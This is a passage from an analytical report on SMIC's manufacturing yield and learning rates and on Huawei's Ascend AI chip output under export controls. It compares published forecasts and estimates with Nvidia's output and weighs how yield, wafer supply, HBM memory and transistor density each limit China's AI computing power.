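Spending more does little to shorten the wait for results either. Engineers can test many changes at once and take some measurements partway through production, but they need finished wafers to learn how a change affects yield. SMIC takes six months to finish a wafer, so it can complete about six full rounds of testing in three years, compared with twelve for TSMC, which takes three months.

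China's past spending also gives reason for caution. Goldberg and colleagues found that the support governments announced between 2010 and 2022 came to $51 for every $1,000 of average annual GDP in South Korea and $42 in China. Despite similar support, South Korea had companies at the technological frontier and China did not. Goldberg and colleagues attribute much of China's difficulty to its poorer access to foreign technology.

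### What SMIC's progress shows

The strongest evidence that SMIC is learning quickly is the Financial Times report that the yield on Huawei's AI chips doubled from 20 to 40 percent in a year. CSIS's sources disputed this. If the yield did double, extra volume probably wasn't the main reason. Doubling the yield halves the cost of a die, and at a learning rate of 20 percent that takes almost nine times the cumulative output. SMIC had already been making phone chips on N+2 for some time, so its cumulative output on the process probably didn't grow that much in a year. Engineers may have found and fixed a few large problems, as Hatch and Mowery would expect. Huawei may also have started to accept dies with more defects.

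Even on the more favourable figures, SMIC has learned more slowly than TSMC did. A 40 percent yield about a year and a half after the first N+2 phone went on sale implies 0.14 defects per cm². TSMC reached 0.09 in half that time.

SMIC's denser N+3 process is clearer evidence of progress. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC got it into phones using equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools. But Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted in the same article, expects significant yield problems because the finest wires are so close together.

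So SMIC has learned under export controls more than once. There is much less evidence that spending determines how fast it learns. Outsiders don't know how many wafers it has processed or how its yield has changed with each batch, so they can't calculate its learning rate.

### Does a new process restart the curve?

If SMIC lost everything it had learned each time it introduced a process, the state would have to pay for the same learning again every few years. Irwin and Klenow found evidence of such loss in memory chips, where experience with one generation made a real difference to the next in only two of seven cases. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that chipmakers were more likely to adopt a new process if they had experience with the one just before it, but that experience with older processes made no detectable difference.

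The evidence from contract chipmakers is more encouraging. In Goldberg and colleagues' model, a chipmaker learns 18 percent as much from a wafer made on another process as from one made on the same process. If SMIC had made 10 million dies on N+2, it would start N+3 with experience equivalent to having made 1.8 million dies on N+3.

TSMC used its short-lived 10 nm process largely to learn about yield, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging*. TSMC says this experience helped it reduce defects in N7 faster than in any earlier process. N7+ then caught up with N7 within months.

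N+3 is more like these cases than like a new generation of memory, because it builds on N+2. Some of its wiring layers have the same spacing as N+2's, so SMIC's experience with them should carry over. But the finest layer has changed the most, and most of the new defects probably come from it.

Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process without EUV, but SMIC would probably have to use quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer. They expect the move from N+3 to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the move from N+2 to N+3, with less room for error.

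Restarting the learning curve with each new process would not be very expensive. Even if SMIC went back to $700 a die every three years, the state would pay at most $1.9 billion each time in the example with $10,000 wafers. But at 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would need five and a half years to reach $200 a die, so it would abandon each process before getting there. It could instead keep making AI chips on an older process and accept lower density in return for more working dies.

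### How learning and scarce wafers affect each other

Learning lowers cost and raises the limit on how many chips a factory can make, but a factory with few wafers also learns more slowly. The table shows both effects for a new process, starting when it has made 100,000 good 665 mm² dies from 7,000 wafers, a yield of 18 percent. As before, a wafer is assumed to cost $10,000, and the part of a die's cost above $125 is assumed to fall by 20 percent with each doubling of output.

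| Wafers per month | Yield after one year | Yield after three years | Good dies per month after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 37% | 47% | 260,000 |
| 20,000 | 47% | 57% | 910,000 |
| 100,000 | 62% | 71% | 5.7 million |

With 7,000 wafers a month, the factory takes about three years to reach the yield it would reach in one year with 20,000. Its monthly output of good dies still rises to 2.6 times the starting level without any new machines. The gains come early, so even a small factory can raise its limit substantially if it learns at a typical rate.

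An established process improves much more slowly. If SMIC has used 13,000 wafers a month for N+2 phone chips over two years, it has already processed 312,000 wafers. Doubling that total at 20,000 wafers a month would take about 16 months and cut costs by only about a fifth.

Phone chips also weaken the case for subsidising unprofitable AI chips. Phone-chip wafers go through the same machines as AI-chip wafers and many of the same steps, so engineers can use them to find most of the random defects that ruin Ascend dies. Customers pay for these wafers, so the state doesn't have to. SMIC can learn about some problems, such as missed speed and power limits, only by making the AI chips themselves. But moving wafers from phones to AI chips would increase the supply of AI chips more than it would speed up learning.

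SMIC would usually benefit from setting aside some wafers for experiments, even when wafers are scarce and it may be tempted to sell them all. If engineers used 1,000 of one month's 20,000 wafers, SMIC would lose 5 percent of that month's output. If the experiments raised the yield from 35 to 37 percent, output would be almost 6 percent higher in every later month.

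## What Chinese output since 2023 shows

Production estimates now allow a rough test of forecasts by analysts on both sides. Huawei doesn't publish its output, so the figures for past years are estimates, and those for 2026 rest on models and reports of Huawei's plans.

### What the cost side predicted

The Kirin 9000S, SMIC's first 7 nm phone processor for Huawei, appeared in the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023. Patel and colleagues found its performance and power use similar to those of Qualcomm chips that were one or two years old, and concluded that the export controls were failing. They argued that SMIC could buy the same scanners that TSMC had used to make more than 100,000 7 nm wafers a month, and that subsidies could cover the extra cost of going further without EUV. They made several forecasts, on the assumption that the restrictions stayed as they were:

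- SMIC could easily reach 30,000 7 nm wafers a month in its first 7 nm factory, which would have all its scanners by mid-2024.
- At a 50 percent yield, those wafers would hold more than 10 million good dies a year of the size Nvidia uses in the H100.
- Within two years, SMIC would make AI chips comparable to Nvidia's A100 in significant volumes.
- Huawei and SMIC would have a 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026, and large AI chips soon afterwards.

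The wafer forecast was based on 15 scanners, each making 165 exposures an hour, and 60 exposures per wafer. The scanners would all have to run day and night all month to process 30,000 wafers. At the 500 hours a month assumed earlier, they could process about 20,600, close to the 20,000 that CSIS reported in early 2025.

The 5 nm forecast was about right on timing. SMIC's N+3 process was used in phones and then in the Ascend 950PR, which was in mass production by early 2026. But N+3 has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, whereas Patel and colleagues had expected more than 130 million.

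Patel and colleagues were much too optimistic about Chinese AI chips. Huawei shipped many Ascend chips by 2025, but largely with dies from TSMC. Its estimated output for 2026 contains about 3 million dies, most of them half the size of an H100's. However, Patel and colleagues wrote before the restrictions covered HBM and the equipment for making it.

In a more cautious forecast, Harjani expected SMIC to get from 7 nm to 5 nm because it would tolerate a low yield, but thought 3 nm chips might be impractical with DUV. Harjani also doubted that money could buy innovation and warned that heavy state intervention might become the Chinese chip industry's biggest obstacle.

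By September 2025, Patel and colleagues had come to expect HBM to limit China's output of AI chips, though they still considered DUV scanners good enough for a buyer who could ignore or subsidise the costs. As evidence, they noted that China had asked for looser controls on HBM in trade talks with the United States, but not for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

### What the limit side predicted

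Hogan (2023), in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress*, doubted that SMIC could mass-produce 7 nm chips. The Mate 60 Pro had sold out almost immediately, which Hogan took to mean that stock was limited. Analysts at the bank Jefferies also expected a very small volume, and suspected that some of the phones contained old TSMC chips.

A phone can also sell out because demand is high, and Hogan's doubt has not held up. In October 2026, Huawei said it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. At 321 good dies per wafer, that would take about 310,000 wafers, or roughly 8,000 a month since the Mate 60 Pro came out. Some of the products may contain older chips, but this volume is clearly mass production.

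In December 2025, McGuire made more detailed forecasts of Huawei's AI chip output. In the median case, Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. A second case doubled all three figures. Even in the second case, Huawei would produce only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire argued that the controls on equipment had limited both the quality and the number of China's chips, and that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's.

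Epoch AI reached a similar result in 2026 with a different method, estimating how many chips Huawei could complete with the memory available from each source. It got 1.5 million, midway between McGuire's two cases for that year. It put Huawei's computing power at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the edge of its confidence intervals. The agreement gives McGuire's forecast some support, but both figures are estimates, so it doesn't check the forecast against an actual count.

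### How many chips Huawei has made

Some published figures count dies and others count packages. A 910B has one logic die, while a 910C or a 950 has two.

| Source | Year | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire | 2025 | 200,000 | AI chips made in China |
| Patel and colleagues | 2024 | 507,000 | Finished Ascends, including those with TSMC dies |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Finished Ascends, including those with TSMC dies |
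| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Finished Ascends |
| Bloomberg, cited by McGuire | 2026 | 600,000 | Ascend chips |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Finished Ascends, half of them without HBM |

The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. If the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 counted only chips with dies from Chinese factories, it and the higher estimates could both be right. Patel and colleagues thought 200,000 was far too low. McGuire thought it was plausible and told ChinaTalk that Bloomberg's report supported it. According to that report, 600,000 chips in 2026 would be double the previous year's output, which implies 300,000 in 2025.

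McGuire also attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. The September 2025 article by Patel and colleagues has a similar figure for finished chips, but for 2026. For 2025, it gives 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each, for a total of 1.46 million dies. McGuire may have confused the two years or used a different SemiAnalysis estimate.

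Confusing dies with packages can also hide growth. Output doubled from 1.5 million dies in 2025 to 3 million in 2026, but those 3 million dies make only 1.5 million packages, so a reader who compared 2025 dies with 2026 packages would see no growth. Most of the 2026 dies are smaller, so the total area of working silicon grew by only about half.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. The estimate is about five times the forecast that Patel and colleagues based on domestic memory.

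### New figures from autumn 2026

In September 2026, Xu Zhijun, a rotating chair of Huawei, told reporters that the company did not have enough capacity even for Chinese demand. Asked how Huawei would encourage Chinese AI companies to train models on its Ascend chips, Xu replied that the real question was how many it could supply, according to 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026).

This is some of the best evidence that customers could not get all the chips they were willing to buy. However, Xu blamed a worldwide shortage, mentioning optical parts and memory, and expected supply to catch up with demand around 2029 globally and possibly later in China. Huawei has reasons to advertise strong demand and to avoid crediting American controls, so its account of what caused the shortage deserves less trust than its admission that there was one.

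Xu also said that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 systems of 384 Ascend 910Cs, which would contain at least 384,000 chips. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives the same number of 910C systems. 董's *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！新款AI芯片将提前9个月推出* (2026) instead reports that the systems used the newer Ascend 950. That is hard to believe, because the 950 version Huawei exhibited in July has 1,024 chips. A thousand of those systems would need a million 950s with fast memory, three times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole year.

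The 950DT, which needs HBM, may also arrive later than Epoch AI assumed. Xu expected large-scale supply to begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese memory maker was producing HBM in volume yet. If Huawei finished none of the 320,000 950DT chips in Epoch AI's estimate by year-end, its 2026 output would fall to about 1.2 million.

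According to 董, Huawei now plans to launch the 960DT in early 2027, three quarters ahead of its original plan, and has moved the 960PR up by one quarter. The 970 and 980 are due in 2028 and 2029. McGuire had expected no Huawei chip to beat Nvidia's H200 before the end of 2027, but the 960DT may do so most of a year earlier.

But a launch date is weak evidence of volume. Xu admitted that even the 950PR, on sale since early 2026, was not available in large numbers. The Chinese economist Liu Gang similarly argues in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) that better chip designs are not enough if manufacturing can't keep up.

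### From chips to computing power

Epoch AI converts most chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their operations per second in FP8, an 8-bit number format, by the H100's 1,979 trillion. The Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about half an H100. The 910C does not support FP8, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 in a 16-bit format and counts it as about 0.79 of an H100.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
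|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 0.38 million |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 0.16 million |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 0.34 million |
| All Ascends | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 0.88 million |
| All Nvidia AI chips | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips, and its average chip is 6.6 times as powerful, so it leads in total computing power by a factor of about 26.

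By the same conversion, Huawei's growth has slowed. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, the shipments that Patel and colleagues report come to about 0.2 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 0.58 million in 2025. The number of chips nearly doubles in 2026, but total computing power rises by only about half because the 950 is weaker than the 910C. If the 950DTs slip into 2027, the total for 2026 is 0.72 million, or about 3 percent of Nvidia's.

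These figures are based on the chips' specifications. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, compared with the 79 percent its specifications suggest. Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. Counting only chips with domestic HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship 1.4 percent as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028.

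### Why better yield would not make each chip faster

Yield affects how many working chips SMIC gets from each wafer, but not how much each one can compute. Even if every die worked, each 950 would do only about a seventh as much FP4 arithmetic as Nvidia's B300.

An older process lowers performance in two main ways. It fits fewer transistors into the same area, about half as many for N+3, which leaves room for fewer arithmetic units. Older transistors also tend to use more energy each time they switch. A chip can only get rid of so much heat, so the designer has to run it more slowly or leave some units out.

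Huawei could make up for this with more silicon, but scanners limit the size of each die, so beyond that limit it has to put more dies in each package. McGuire points out that the 910B and 910C are already among the most powerful 7 nm chips ever made. Nvidia's last AI chip at 7 nm was the A100, which came out in 2020.

Yield does have an indirect effect on performance, because it probably led Huawei to choose small dies for the 950. If better yield let Huawei use two 800 mm² dies instead of two 400 mm² ones, and performance rose in proportion, each chip would be twice as fast. The B300 would still be more than three times as fast as that chip. Part of the remaining gap comes from Nvidia's chip design, and better manufacturing would not close that part.

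SMIC is unlikely to catch up on density soon. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. Nvidia plans to stack logic dies in 2028, which could widen its advantage to nearly fourfold. Huawei has a similar technique, LogicFolding, but does not plan to use it in its Ascend AI chips until 2030. It is starting with phone chips and reports a 54 percent density increase for its 2026 Kirin.

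Stacking dies would make yield matter more. Epoch AI calculates that if dies are stacked in pairs without being tested first, about half the stacks would work with 137 mm² phone dies at a 70 percent yield, but only about 1 percent would work with 800 mm² dies from the same process. Low yield could therefore delay the stacking that Huawei is counting on to overcome its older process.

### What better yield, more wafers, more memory or a denser process would change

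A rough calculation can separate the causes of the shortfall. It starts with Epoch AI's 2026 estimate and applies four improvements to the 1.07 million Ascend 950s, one after another. It holds the 910Cs constant because they depend on a stock of foreign memory.

One wafer now gives about 20 finished 950s, so Huawei needs around 4,500 wafers a month for them. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributed article, puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity at 43 percent. On the low estimate of that capacity, Huawei would get 8,600 wafers a month. That would be enough for the 950s and some 910Cs, but not also for Huawei's phones.

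If SMIC matched TSMC's estimated yield of 60 percent on a 665 mm² die, about 74 percent of the 950's smaller dies would work, and each wafer would give 42 finished chips. The next steps in the calculation are to triple the number of wafers, provide HBM for every chip, and double the process density, which is assumed to double each chip's performance.

| Each row keeps the improvements above it | All Ascends, million H100-equivalents | Only Ascends with HBM, million H100-equivalents |
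|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| TSMC's yield | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Three times as many wafers | 3.7 | 0.50 |
| HBM for every chip | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Twice the transistor density | 7.2 | 7.2 |

At TSMC's yield, the same wafers would give Huawei at most 0.6 million more H100-equivalents, and only if it could find ordinary memory and buyers for 1.2 million more 950PRs. Huawei would get no more chips with HBM. Phone chips would also need 2,000 to 3,000 fewer wafers a month, and the freed wafers could make roughly another million 950PRs. Even with both gains, Huawei's output would stay below a tenth of Nvidia's.

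Tripling the wafers to about 13,400 a month has a larger effect, but again only on chips without HBM. SMIC could already supply that many if the high estimate of its capacity is right. Huawei would have to make fewer phones if the low estimate of 20,000 a month is right.

More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would not raise the figures in the first column, because H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic. But it would turn millions of 950PRs into 950DTs, which are much better for generating text and training models. That would take about 28 times as much HBM as Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese suppliers in 2026. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, sees CXMT's decision to go ahead as a sign of how short China is of memory.

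A process twice as dense would bring Huawei to 31 percent of Nvidia's output. SMIC would probably need EUV to reach that density, and EUV would also save scanner time.

A threefold gap would remain even then. If Nvidia gets 38 good dies from each wafer, as in the earlier estimate for the B200, its 5.9 million chips take about 26,000 wafers a month. That is nearly twice what Huawei would have after the tripling. Nvidia would also get about 1.7 times as much computing power from each wafer, presumably through better design and higher power limits.

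How much each step seems to add depends on the order of the steps. If Huawei already had the extra wafers, the HBM and the denser process, raising SMIC's yield to TSMC's level would add 3.6 million H100-equivalents instead of 0.6 million. Low yield therefore reduces China's computing power only slightly while memory is scarce, but would reduce it far more if the other shortages ended.

### What each side can claim

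Those who argued that low yield only raises costs were right that SMIC would mass-produce 7 nm chips without EUV and move on to a denser process, despite poor yields. Huawei also found a market for the products. This success is clearest in phone chips, which have small dies and need no HBM.

Predictions of a cap have been more accurate for AI chips. Huawei's share of computing power is about what McGuire expected, and Huawei says it can't meet demand. But this doesn't show that yield is the limit, because in the calculation above, improving yield alone adds no chips with HBM. The memory shortage and the older process account for much more of the gap than yield does.

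The two sides also tend to measure success differently. China's absolute output has grown quickly. Huawei's computing power more than quadrupled between 2024 and 2026 on the estimates above, though foreign dies and memory made much of that growth possible. If Huawei accounts for 80 percent of domestic production, as Epoch AI assumes, Chinese companies together will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

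In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, yet the computing power it produces falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia also makes more chips and improves each one faster. China's share of world production is even lower than these percentages suggest, because companies such as Google and AMD also make AI chips.

The trend in share also depends on whether the count includes chips with foreign memory. With only domestic HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to rise from about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1 percent in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

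The compute China can use also depends on imports. McGuire calculated that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Xu claims that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market. That could be true even if Chinese output is low, because American rules restrict what Nvidia can sell there.

For training a particular model, the absolute number of chips matters more than the share. Huawei is testing a cluster of 256,000 chips, and its chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, expects six or seven Chinese companies to be training leading models within two years. The 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would be enough for one such cluster. Seven companies with one cluster each would need about 1.8 million chips.
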